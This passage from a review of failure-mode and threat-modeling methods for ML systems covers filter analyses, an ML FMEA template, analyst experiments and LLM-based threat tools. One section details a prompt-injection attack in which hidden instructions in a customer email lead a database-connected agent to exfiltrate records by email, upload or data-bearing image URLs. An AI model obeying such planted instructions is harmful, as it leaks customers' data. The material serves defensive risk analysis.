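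The first author led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each, while three co-authors commented on drafts. Four of the authors had done FMEA and STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

The FMEA of data processing took each filter in turn and asked how it could fail: completely, partly, by removing too much, or in some unintended way. These are the rows for the filter that removes sensitive data:

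| Failure mode | Cause | Current control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes no sensitive data | Nobody required the filter | Team checks for filtering before training | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Lets some sensitive data through | Wrong threshold | Team watches what the model produces | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Removes harmless data as well | Wrong threshold | Team tracks how much the filter removes | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

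A leaky filter has almost four times the RPN of a missing one, even though a missing filter is slightly more severe. The team would notice a missing filter before training, but would probably notice a leaky one only after the model had reproduced someone's data.

Rismani and colleagues saw clear social or ethical implications in 12 of the 22 failure modes at this scope. One of the 12, which both methods found, was new to the researchers. A filter meant to remove other languages might also remove English words that are recent or that only certain social groups use. The finished model would then handle those words badly, and artists from those groups might stop using it.

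For the STPA, the researchers started with losses, such as a loss of creativity or diversity, and hazards that could lead to them, such as a training set that represents too few kinds of people. Their diagram included a responsible ML team that sets requirements, a product team that builds the filters, and the automated filters. One command in the diagram was "set requirements for data filtering". When they asked what would happen if this command came too late, they found that the product team could prepare its data without the necessary filters.

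Only the STPA found problems of this kind between teams. At the integration scope, it also showed that the product team lacked feedback when adjusting the image model, since it didn't see the results from filters that the responsible ML team had designed. Rismani and colleagues don't name any problem that only the FMEA found, though they consider it especially thorough for processes.

The difference may come from scope rather than method. The FMEA listed only filtering operations as steps, while the STPA diagram included the people who decide on them. An FMEA with "give the product team its requirements" as a step would have had an obvious row for late delivery. The same person also led both analyses, so an idea from one could easily have carried over to the other.

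Misuse appears in the results mainly as an effect. A weak filter could, for instance, lead to sexual images of people who never consented to them. But none of the printed rows has a person with bad intentions as its cause, and this affects the scores. One row concerns a prompt filter that has fallen behind because nobody updates it:

RPN = 6 × 7 × 7 = 294

The control is for the product team to check user feedback for complaints that the product accepts inappropriate prompts. This may work when a user gets an offensive image by surprise, but someone who wanted the image has no reason to complain. A detection score of 10 would therefore be more realistic for deliberate misuse, raising the RPN to 420. Another row covers the risk that the filter misses Arabic words written in Latin letters. Someone who normally types that way would get past the filter by accident, while someone trying to evade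 it would look for such gaps.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis is hard to validate because it predicts failures that have not happened yet, so they compared their findings with research and press reports. A match confirms that a problem is known, but an unmatched finding could be a real discovery, a mistake, or a problem that companies know about and have not disclosed.

### The development process as a production line

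Car makers use a variant called process FMEA to examine the manufacturing steps instead of the parts of the finished car. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply it to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, treating the model as the manufactured part. They come from Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Paul Schmitt justified the approach by saying that a team with a quality process will get a quality model.

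They divide development into 11 steps and list several potential failures for each, along with ways to prevent them. The table gives one example per step:

| Step | A potential failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Manually collected data doesn't match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
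| 3. Ingest data (bring it into one store) | Delays leave the model with outdated data | Check the quality of incoming data |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records get into training | Check the format automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data (clean and rescale it) | Poor handling of missing values causes bias | Standardize the cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model memorizes its training data | Test it on different subsets of the data |
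| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot undo a bad release | Keep a way back to the previous version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data is unrepresentative | Test in real conditions |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Accuracy declines unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

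In this scheme, deployment means moving the model from the cloud, where memory is plentiful, to the processor in the vehicle. Engineers often have to reshape the model to fit, so they validate it again after deployment, before it goes on the road.

The template is a table in which Schmitt and his co-authors filled in the step, the failure mode, its causes and the best practice that should prevent them. The team using it adds the effect on its own product, the three ratings, and any action with a person responsible for it. Short guide words, such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", help people think of failures.

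The camera team's row on preprocessing could describe a cleaning script that deletes every record with a missing value. The team stores the outside temperature with each photograph, but the sensor often fails in heavy snow, so the script removes most of the snowy signs from the training data.

| Column | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data | Template |
| Guide word | Missing | Template |
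| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing | Template |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | Template |
| Best practice | Standardized cleaning procedure | Template |
| Effect | Car misreads speed limits in snow | Team |
| Severity | 9 | Team |
| Detection | 7 | Team |
| Action | Keep incomplete records; count deletions by weather | Team |

The occurrence score is harder. A factory repeats each step thousands of times, so it can count how often the step goes wrong. The camera team may preprocess its data only a few times a year. It could count faulty preprocessing runs, lost records or misread signs, and with invented rates and the radiotherapy scale from earlier, each choice gives a different result:

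| What the team counts | Rate | O | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing runs with the error | 10% | 10 | 630 |
| Records that the script deletes | 0.4% | 6 | 378 |
| Signs that the finished model misreads as a result | 0.1% | 4 | 252 |

As with the sticker's score, the team can compare rows only if occurrence means the same thing in all of them.

Some of the suggested remedies also need checking. For a team that chooses the wrong algorithm, Schmitt and colleagues suggest tuning the algorithm's settings automatically. This improves the chosen algorithm but does not show whether another would suit the problem better. At Torc's event, Schmitt made a more fitting suggestion, to train several kinds of model in the same way and compare them. A prefilled table saves time, but a team that copies it without checking each pairing of failure and remedy may record a control that does not address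 the failure.

### Attackers in the pipeline

Schmitt and colleagues describe 37 potential failures across the 11 steps. Only one, a breach during ingestion that exposes sensitive data, is explicitly about security, and they recommend encryption, access controls and audit logs against it. They don't mention data poisoning.

A few of the remedies would also help against poisoning. Automatic checks for outliers could catch a clumsy attempt, and not letting a model continue to learn after deployment would have protected a chatbot like Tay. But a format check accepts an altered photograph if the file is correctly formatted, and encryption does not stop a customer from uploading altered photographs through the proper channel. The camera team would need a separate threat model of the same pipeline. It could reuse the 11 steps and ask who could make each one go wrong on purpose.

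In 2025, the ML FMEA was still a proposal. Schmitt and colleagues wrote that a proof of concept remained to be done and that the method should be one part of a larger safety case, the organized argument that a product is safe enough. A follow-up came out in April 2026. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, present applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and made several changes:

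- A "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system.
- A new "Step 5" for constructing the ground truth, meaning the correct answers from which a model learns, or the reward signal if the model learns from rewards.
- Severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for ML.
- A comparison of the method's documents with the requirements of five standards and technical documents on the safety of AI and automated vehicles.

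The new criteria address ambiguities that arose when people applied the usual FMEA ratings to ML development. The occurrence score for the snowy signs is ambiguous in this way. Step Zero addresses a gap in the assumption that a good process yields a good model. A team can collect, clean and test its data flawlessly and still build a classifier that ignores which lane a sign applies to, if nobody considered lanes at the start. Khlaaf's proposal to begin by describing the operating conditions and hazards addresses the same weakness.

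The new step for ground truth could also make the template more useful against attackers. The 2025 version had no separate step for labels, although wrong labels can ruin a model even when all its photographs are genuine. In the new step, a team can consider both labeling mistakes and deliberate changes to labels. The follow-up's abstract does not list attackers among its additions, so teams may have to think of deliberate changes themselves.

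The abstract describes the method as "proven" and the two applications as illustrating the safety benefits of the new steps. The applications are good evidence that engineers can use the template outside the paper that introduced it. Showing that it makes a vehicle safer would require a measurement, such as how many faults reached road tests with and without it.

### An agent with access to the database

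*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a system's owner could lose and works back to how that loss could happen. Its example is a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking service alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as an assistant. The agent takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, browses the web, runs commands on the developer's computer, and can read and change the database of customers, bookings and invoices.

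The analysis has four stages. First, the analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets, seven in this case. Second, in the impact assessment, the owner rates the harm if an asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the analyst decides who or what could plausibly cause that harm. Here, the possible causes were a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider or an accident. This stage produced nine impact scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. Third, the analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario. Fourth, the analyst estimates the risk of each scenario.

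In one scenario, a malicious customer steals other customers' records by sending a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

- Goal: steal other customers' records. Both of these are necessary:
  - Make the agent follow the attacker's instructions, for example through the attachment
  - Get the records out. Any one of these is enough:
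    - The agent runs a command that uploads them
    - The agent emails them
    - The agent sends the developer a Telegram message with an image whose web address contains the records, and the app contacts that address automatically
    - The agent sends a link containing the records, and the developer clicks on it

Each route gets two ratings. "Capability fit" compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the route requires, and "residual success" is the chance that the route works despite existing controls. A table combines them into a likelihood:

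| | Residual success: low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability fit: low** | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Moderate** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **High** | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve every objective, so the likelihood of the scenario is:

L = min over objectives of [ max over routes of likelihood ]

The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3. Van hamme and colleagues report these results:

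| Scenario | Cause | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox, restricted email recipients, cleaned-up messages | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking service goes down | Competitor | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| | | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
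| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Default settings | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | | Read-only database access | Low | High | 3 |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits the damage a program can do to the rest of the computer. Here it blocks only the upload command. The tool that sends messages runs outside it, so the agent can still email the records or hide them in an image address. Since the formula scores the easiest remaining route, closing one of several equally easy routes leaves the score at 9. The abstract lists network sandboxing among the controls that reduce risk, but on its own it lowers none of the three scores. To lower the theft score to 3, the developer also has to restrict who can receive the agent's emails and strip its messages of web addresses that contain data.

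None of these controls makes it harder to trick the agent. An attacker is still highly likely to achieve the first objective because the agent has to read customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what the agent can do is more effective than trying to filter out every hidden instruction.

However, the scores depend heavily on a few judgments. If a route requires moderate skill from a customer with low capability, the fit is moderate, and good controls reduce the likelihood to low. If the route requires little skill, the fit is high, and the likelihood in the table is never below moderate, so the theft would stay at 2 × 3 = 6 even with every control in place. Van hamme and colleagues say that the customer needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message containing instructions, which suggests that some of these routes may be easy.

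The formula also ignores the number of routes. If an attacker has three independent ways to get data out and each works 40% of the time, at least one works 78% of the time, by the same calculation as for repeated tries. Yet each route might be rated "moderate", and the objective as a whole would then get the same rating. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They recommend looking at the whole tree as well as its easiest route, so the developer would also see that the sandbox had closed one of the routes.

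### What an FMEA of the agent would add

MATRA includes accidents that involve no attacker. In the scenario on corrupted records, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition, so paid bookings disappear too. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

Scoring an accident requires a different rule. A hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, has a moderate likelihood in this analysis, and no control reduces it. The table above would combine "moderate" and "high" into "high", for a risk of 9. Van hamme and colleagues instead cap the result at the likelihood of the hallucination itself. This is sensible because missing controls don't make a model hallucinate more often.

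The impact rating is less consistent. In their asset assessment, they rate the impact of deliberate database corruption as high and that of accidental corruption as moderate. Following their rules, they use the higher rating in the scenario, although the corruption there is accidental. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4 instead of 6 by default, and 2 instead of 3 with read-only access.

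An FMEA would begin with what the agent is supposed to do. For the function "cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days", it might contain rows like these, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels paid bookings too | Command omits the payment condition | Wrong cancellations and refunds | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Leaves some unpaid bookings in place | Command uses the wrong date | Time slots stay blocked; forecasts are too high | 4 | 5 | 8 | 160 |
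| Cannot cancel anything | Agent has read-only access | Developer does the work by hand | 3 | 10 | 1 | 30 |

The detection score is an addition, because MATRA doesn't rate how quickly someone would notice a problem. Customers would report wrong cancellations within hours. The blocked time slots might go unnoticed for months, so their row has the highest RPN even though the harm is smaller. A developer could still reasonably choose to fix the wrong cancellations first.

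In the last row, read-only access halves MATRA's risk score for corrupted records but also prevents the agent from carrying out the request that started the example. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative in which the agent prepares the change and a person confirms it before it takes effect. This would preserve the function, provided the developer reads the change before confirming it. An FMEA team would list "developer confirms without reading" as a separate failure mode.

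The accidental branches of the tree begin with unexpected behavior by the language model, but an FMEA would also bring in other causes. The same bookings could go wrong because the developer's request was ambiguous, someone had changed the meaning of a database column, or the connection dropped halfway through an update. However, an FMEA table would probably not lead anyone to the Telegram image, because sending a message with an image is a function that works, and only someone thinking like an attacker would see it as a way to steal the data.

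### Comparing the three

| | Text-to-image study | ML FMEA | MATRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Steps, functions and commands | Steps in developing a model | Assets and the cost of losing them |
| System | Image generators in general, as artists use them | Any ML model; later a vehicle and a robot | An imagined booking service with a real agent |
| Who did the work | One lead researcher, with comments from three others | The method's own developers | The method's own developers |
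| Main output | 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions | A prefilled template | Nine scenarios, with three risk calculations in detail |
| Attackers | Only in the effects of weak filters | One security breach | Three of the four sources of threats |
| Accidents | Throughout | Throughout | Mainly mistakes by the language model |

In the text-to-image study, only the STPA revealed that one team might give another its requirements too late. But the first step of the ML FMEA includes late data requests among its failures, and Schmitt explained at Torc's event that these requests usually go to a different team. An FMEA can therefore find delays between teams when its list of steps includes the handover. For catching such problems, what the diagram or list leaves out matters more than which of the two methods the analyst uses.

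The starting point also affects how much each analysis covers attackers. Van hamme and colleagues asked who might want to harm each asset, and attackers appear throughout their results. The other two groups asked how a step or function could fail, and their results hardly mention attackers, although prompt filters and uploaded data are obvious targets. This difference fits the earlier argument for two connected analyses, but it is only suggestive because the groups also had different aims. Rismani and colleagues were looking for social and ethical harm, and Schmitt and colleagues for threats to safety.

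A case study can show that people are able to use a method, how long it takes, and what kind of results it produces. The text-to-image study's figure of 10 to 12 hours per analysis is useful for planning, at least for a researcher who has already gathered the information. But no second team analyzed the same image generator or booking service, so the studies don't show whether two experienced engineers with a whiteboard would have listed most of the 47 failure modes in an afternoon or missed half of them. They also can't show what the analysts overlooked, because the only list of problems for each system is the one the analysts wrote.

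Some of the estimates would be easy to test. The developer could set up a copy of the booking service with made-up customers, send the agent a few hundred emails with hidden instructions, and count how often records leave the system under each set of controls. The developer could also use the copy to measure how often the agent writes a faulty database command when nobody is attacking it. That percentage would replace MATRA's "moderate" rating for hallucinations, and the team could convert it into an occurrence score for its FMEA.

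## Experiments on how reliably analysts find failures and threats

To measure what analysts overlook, researchers need a list of problems that does not come from those analysts. They compare it with the analysts' list and calculate two shares:

precision = correct findings / everything the team reported

recall = correct findings / everything on the researchers' list

A team with high precision and low recall raises few false alarms but misses many real failures and threats. Most of these experiments concern ordinary software or hospital procedures, so only some of their findings apply to ML.

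### Student teams with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured both shares for STRIDE. Over two years, 41 master's students in computer science, working in 10 teams, analyzed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. After three lectures, they drew a data flow diagram, applied the STRIDE categories to each element and wrote up the threats. They began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. In a third year, 16 more students analyzed a version with controls on logins and permissions.

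| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Hours of work per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. The weakest team found 8 threats and the strongest found 53, so recall ranged from 13% to 96%. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats.

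The recall figure is worse than it sounds, because the students were working from a published catalog of threats. Two experts decided which entries applied to the newspaper system, and counted an entry as missed if a team's report contained no example of it. The average team missed almost two-thirds of the relevant entries. Scandariato and colleagues thought that the number of entries had overwhelmed the students, especially for denial of service. An ML team that adopts a list of 78 risks could easily have the same trouble.

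The scoring also counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalog, so the experiment did not test whether students would think of new threats. If the newspaper system had contained an ML model, a team could have ignored evasion and model theft without lowering its score.

Some evidence suggests that the exercise was still useful. The third-year students wrote security requirements for logins and permissions both before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that the system could identify its users. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. But the study had no comparison group, and students who had spent the same hours on the system without STRIDE might have improved too.

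In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) assigned 110 master's students in 27 teams to use either STRIDE per element or STRIDE per interaction. Teams using STRIDE per element examine one part of the diagram at a time, while teams using STRIDE per interaction examine a flow together with the parts at both ends, such as a sensor that sends readings to a gateway. All the teams analyzed the same home monitoring system in a four-hour session.

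| | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 14 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |

The difference in recall was the only one in the table that was statistically significant. It is a little surprising, since looking at two parts together should reveal more. The second version had more complicated instructions, and the teams that used it drew somewhat larger diagrams. Either might explain the result. The result doesn't settle whether analysts should look for longer chains of steps, because a pair of parts is a very short chain.

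The recall of 0.62 can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.36, because the two experiments used different systems, editions of STRIDE and answer keys. For planning, a company could assume that one inexperienced team will miss between 40% and 65% of the threats that an expert with a catalog would accept.

Professionals may do better than students, but the evidence is limited. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which analysts first examine the assets and then follow scenarios through the diagram. The study involved 15 practitioners at two automotive organizations, with one team per method at each. Teams using the two methods found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect.

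This favors starting from assets, as MATRA does for agents, but four teams are weak evidence at most. Among student teams using the same method, the best found more than six times as many threats as the worst, so a twofold difference between a few teams could easily come from differences between their members.

### Two hospital teams, one process

The most informative experiment on FMEA is reported in Shebl (2010), *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Two teams at a hospital trust in England worked in parallel, and both analyzed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Shebl gave both teams the same first and last step and let them define the steps in between.

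The two teams mapped the process similarly. Each then listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The overlap was about a third of each list and a fifth of the 83 different failures they found in total.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two catches by checking how many animals turn up in both, and the same formula works for lists of failures:

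N ≈ (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, there were about 147 failures in total. One team would have found 34% of them, and the two together 56%. Neither condition holds exactly. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. But Shebl sometimes had to match one broad entry with several narrow ones, and missing a few real matches would make the estimate too high. The total of 147 is therefore a rough estimate, but it makes it very unlikely that a list of 50 rows was close to complete.

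The scores agreed even less than the lists. None of the 17 shared failures had the same RPN in both analyses:

| Shared failure | RPN, first team | RPN, second team |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not check the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Staff give a dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Nurse identifies the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |

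The RPNs of the shared failures added up to 1,165 for the first team and 4,518 for the second. The teams also ranked these failures differently, which uniformly harsher scoring by the second team would not explain. The correlation between their rankings by RPN was about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Their top five failures did not overlap, so a hospital with money for five improvements would have spent it on entirely different things depending on which team it had asked. The first team's top five included doctors who prescribe without checking the patient's kidney function, while the second team put late doses and wrong infusion rates at the top.

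Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the way a team combines its members' ratings can also change the ranking. Individual opinions varied considerably. Ashley and Armitage suggest that members discuss their ratings until they agree, because discussion reveals reasons for disagreement that a calculation would hide. This should help within a team, but it would not have helped Shebl's two teams agree with each other, because they never met.

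Two teams could agree and both be wrong, so Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had omitted. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most common failure in the reports.

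The teams also expected failures to be more frequent and more severe than the reports suggested. They expected most to recur at least monthly, while the staff who filed reports mostly expected a recurrence about once a year. This is weaker evidence against the teams, because staff don't report every incident and an FMEA is supposed to consider how bad a failure could be. These reasons do less to excuse the teams' handling of omitted doses. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) concluded that mapping the process together was worthwhile, but advised against using the scores to set priorities.

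Many of these findings probably apply to ML teams. The hospital team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists put "pharmacy review" on its map twice. Similarly, a camera team with two data engineers and no one from the repair shop would presumably list many labeling errors but few physical faults such as scratched lenses. In the text-to-image study, a different lead researcher might have produced a list substantially different from the 47 failure modes reported.

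### What multiplying the ratings does

The RPN would still have problems even if every team agreed on its ratings, because it multiplies severity, occurrence and detection scores as if they were quantities, when they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, conclude that the product has no valid mathematical meaning.

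A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2 has an RPN of 40, and so does one with severity 4, occurrence 5 and detection 2, although the first could be a rare fatal crash and the second a fairly common nuisance. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products, so many dissimilar failures must share a value. The values are also unevenly spaced. None is a multiple of 11, and the highest after 1,000 is 900.

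The product also reacts unevenly to small changes in the ratings:

| Ratings (S × O × D) | RPN | After raising severity by one point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 × 8 | 192 | 256 | +64 |
| 8 × 3 × 8 | 192 | 216 | +24 |

A one-point disagreement between two analysts on severity counts for almost three times as much in the first row as in the second.

Where a scale has percentages behind it, the product can even put two failures in the wrong order. Take two failures with a severity of 8, invented figures, and the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues use:

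| | Happens in | O | Goes uncaught in | D | RPN | Uncaught failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 4% of cases | 9 | 1% of failures | 4 | 288 | 4 |
| Failure B | 0.1% of cases | 4 | 25% of failures | 10 | 320 | 2.5 |

B has the higher RPN, but A gets past the checks more often and does the same harm. The percentages gave the right ranking before the team converted them to scores. An ML team can often measure such percentages by running a model on test data, and when it has them, it should multiply them instead of the scores. This doesn't work for severity, which has no natural unit unless the team is willing to put a price on injuries.

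The car industry responded to the objection with the action priority, which a team looks up in a table as high, medium or low. The team does not multiply the ratings, so it no longer matters whether 8 is twice as bad as 4. The table can also give severity more weight than the other two ratings, and treat a rare fatal crash differently from a common nuisance.

However, the table still relies on judgment, because someone had to decide in advance which combinations of ratings deserve a high priority. A table written for car parts may not suit a language model. Three levels also leave many ties, so a team with 40 high-priority rows and money for five still has to choose. Above all, the ratings still come from the team. A table can't resolve the disagreement if a second team gives the same failure a much higher severity, and it can't rank a failure that the team didn't list, such as the omitted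 doses. The hospital experiments all used the RPN, so they don't show whether teams would agree more often on an action priority.

The objection also applies to newer methods. An agent risk score that multiplies ratings from 1 to 3 has the same flaw, and a DREAD score averages ranks that also lack a common unit.

### Language models as analysts

If one team misses half of the problems, an inexpensive second opinion would help, and several groups have tested whether a language model can give one. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) checks results against the known vulnerabilities in two applications that other people deliberately built with security holes for training purposes. AzureGoat has 7 known vulnerabilities. VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

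ThreMoLIA's developers gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to their tool, which they ran on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from STRIDE. An expert then judged which known vulnerabilities the resulting threats covered.

| Application | Known vulnerabilities | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, first attempt | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
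| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities in the AI support, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all of them. ThreMoLIA also found more of the other 53 vulnerabilities, 48 compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool, so the AI part doesn't explain the whole difference. ThreMoLIA's best result on VulnBank used extra project documents and combined the output of two configurations. This is weak evidence that two passes find more than one, as with the two hospital teams.

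The measure favors long lists because Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms. They reasoned that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That is partly fair, but a tool that listed every threat in every catalog would get a perfect score, and someone would have to review the whole list. They also tested their own tool, and GPT-5 may have learned about these public applications in training. They renamed both applications to reduce this risk, though a model might still recognize the design. No human team did the same task, so ThreMoLIA's overall coverage of 93% cannot be compared with the students' 36%.

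LLM-based tools have done less well in comparisons with human analysts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of human analysts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on the threats that experts find. Prompt wording mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. These findings need not contradict those of Adamov and colleagues, because the known vulnerabilities in a training application are often standard mistakes that a language model has seen in thousands of examples, while experts tend to find threats specific to the system.

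Language models are not yet reliable even at sorting threats into the six STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that the best of five models classified threats to 5G phone networks with 72% accuracy. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) also studied 5G threats and tested models with additional training in the field. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. A wrong category is often harmless, as it was for the sticker on the road sign, but it does harm if the team picks its countermeasure by category.

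In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) had several language models simulate a meeting of analysts discussing a system, and found that this could make the list of privacy threats more accurate and complete.

Asking experts for their opinion of a finished threat model is a much weaker test. In *Auspex* (2025), experts mostly agreed that the tool's threat models were of good quality and its scenarios realistic. But experts reading a list of plausible threats have no particular reason to think of the ones it omits.

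These tests are about threats, but an experiment on other engineering documents gives reason for caution about using language models for FMEA. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared documents written by language models with those written by human experts. The two were close on an automatic measure of similarity, but when the researchers read them side by side, they found that the models fixed requirements too early, specified too much and gave unsupported estimates. Unsupported estimates would be the most damaging of these faults in an FMEA. A model will readily supply an occurrence score of 4, and a reader of the table can't tell whether it is based on 16,855 tests or on no data at all. A team could let the model propose failure modes, which people can check one by one, and assign the scores itself.

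All of these results age quickly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models have been released since. The method of Adamov and colleagues is more durable, because anyone can run a new model on the same two applications and repeat the count.

### Testing the two methods together

None of these experiments gave analysts both FMEA and threat modeling, and none measured how well people find accidents and attacks in the same ML system. VulnBank comes closest, but it contains only security holes. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against combining the methods on ML systems.

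*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) is a registered report, a study plan published before the data are collected. It proposes testing how diagrams and language models help people check security threats, using a balanced design that separates the effects of the two aids. The researchers began with a pilot of 41 students and intend to continue with practitioners.

Carrying this over to FMEA and threat modeling involves a trap. A group that uses both methods produces two lists, and two lists are longer than one whatever the method. In Shebl's experiment, a second FMEA by other people raised the number of failures from 50 to 83. An experiment that compared "FMEA" with "FMEA plus threat modeling" would credit the combination with this gain. The fair comparison is between two analyses of the same kind and one of each:

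1. Build a test system with a hidden answer key, for example a copy of the booking service with its agent. Plant problems that arise by accident, problems that need an attacker, and some that either could cause.
2. Divide the participants into pairs of teams and assign the pairs at random. In some pairs both teams do an FMEA, in some both do a threat model, and in some each team does a different one. Everyone gets the same number of hours.
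3. Merge the two lists from each pair. Let people who don't know which methods the pair used compare the result with the key.
4. Calculate recall separately for accidents and attacks, and count false alarms.
5. Ask each pair to rank its findings and propose fixes for the first five. Run the system to see how much harm each planted problem really does, and whether the fixes cause new ones.

A further group could fill in one merged table, which would test the argument for two connected analyses over a single list.

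The number of participants is the main obstacle. To detect a difference δ in recall between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, each group needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of recall from one team to the next. Scandariato and colleagues measured a σ of 0.25. If pairs of teams varied as much as their teams did, detecting a difference of 0.15 would take 44 pairs in each group. With four people to a team and three groups, that comes to more than 1,000 people.

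The study would need far fewer pairs if each pair analyzed two different systems, using a different combination of methods for each, because a strong pair would tend to do well on both. If the correlation between a pair's two results were 0.7, about 14 pairs would be enough to compare two of the combinations. The researchers would have to vary the order, since people who have just finished a threat model will still be thinking about attackers when they start an FMEA.

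The answer key can also be biased, because researchers can only plant problems they have thought of and may unwittingly choose ones that suit their favorite method. They could instead take the problems from incident reports about similar systems, which is how the omitted doses were discovered.

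## What organizations do and what rules require

In the experiments, researchers gave analysts a system, a method and a deadline. Outside a study, someone in the organization first has to decide that an analysis is worth doing. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how well organizations prepare for ML failures, but most cover only attacks or only accidents. Some laws and standards now require organizations to deal with both.

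### Attacks that practitioners report

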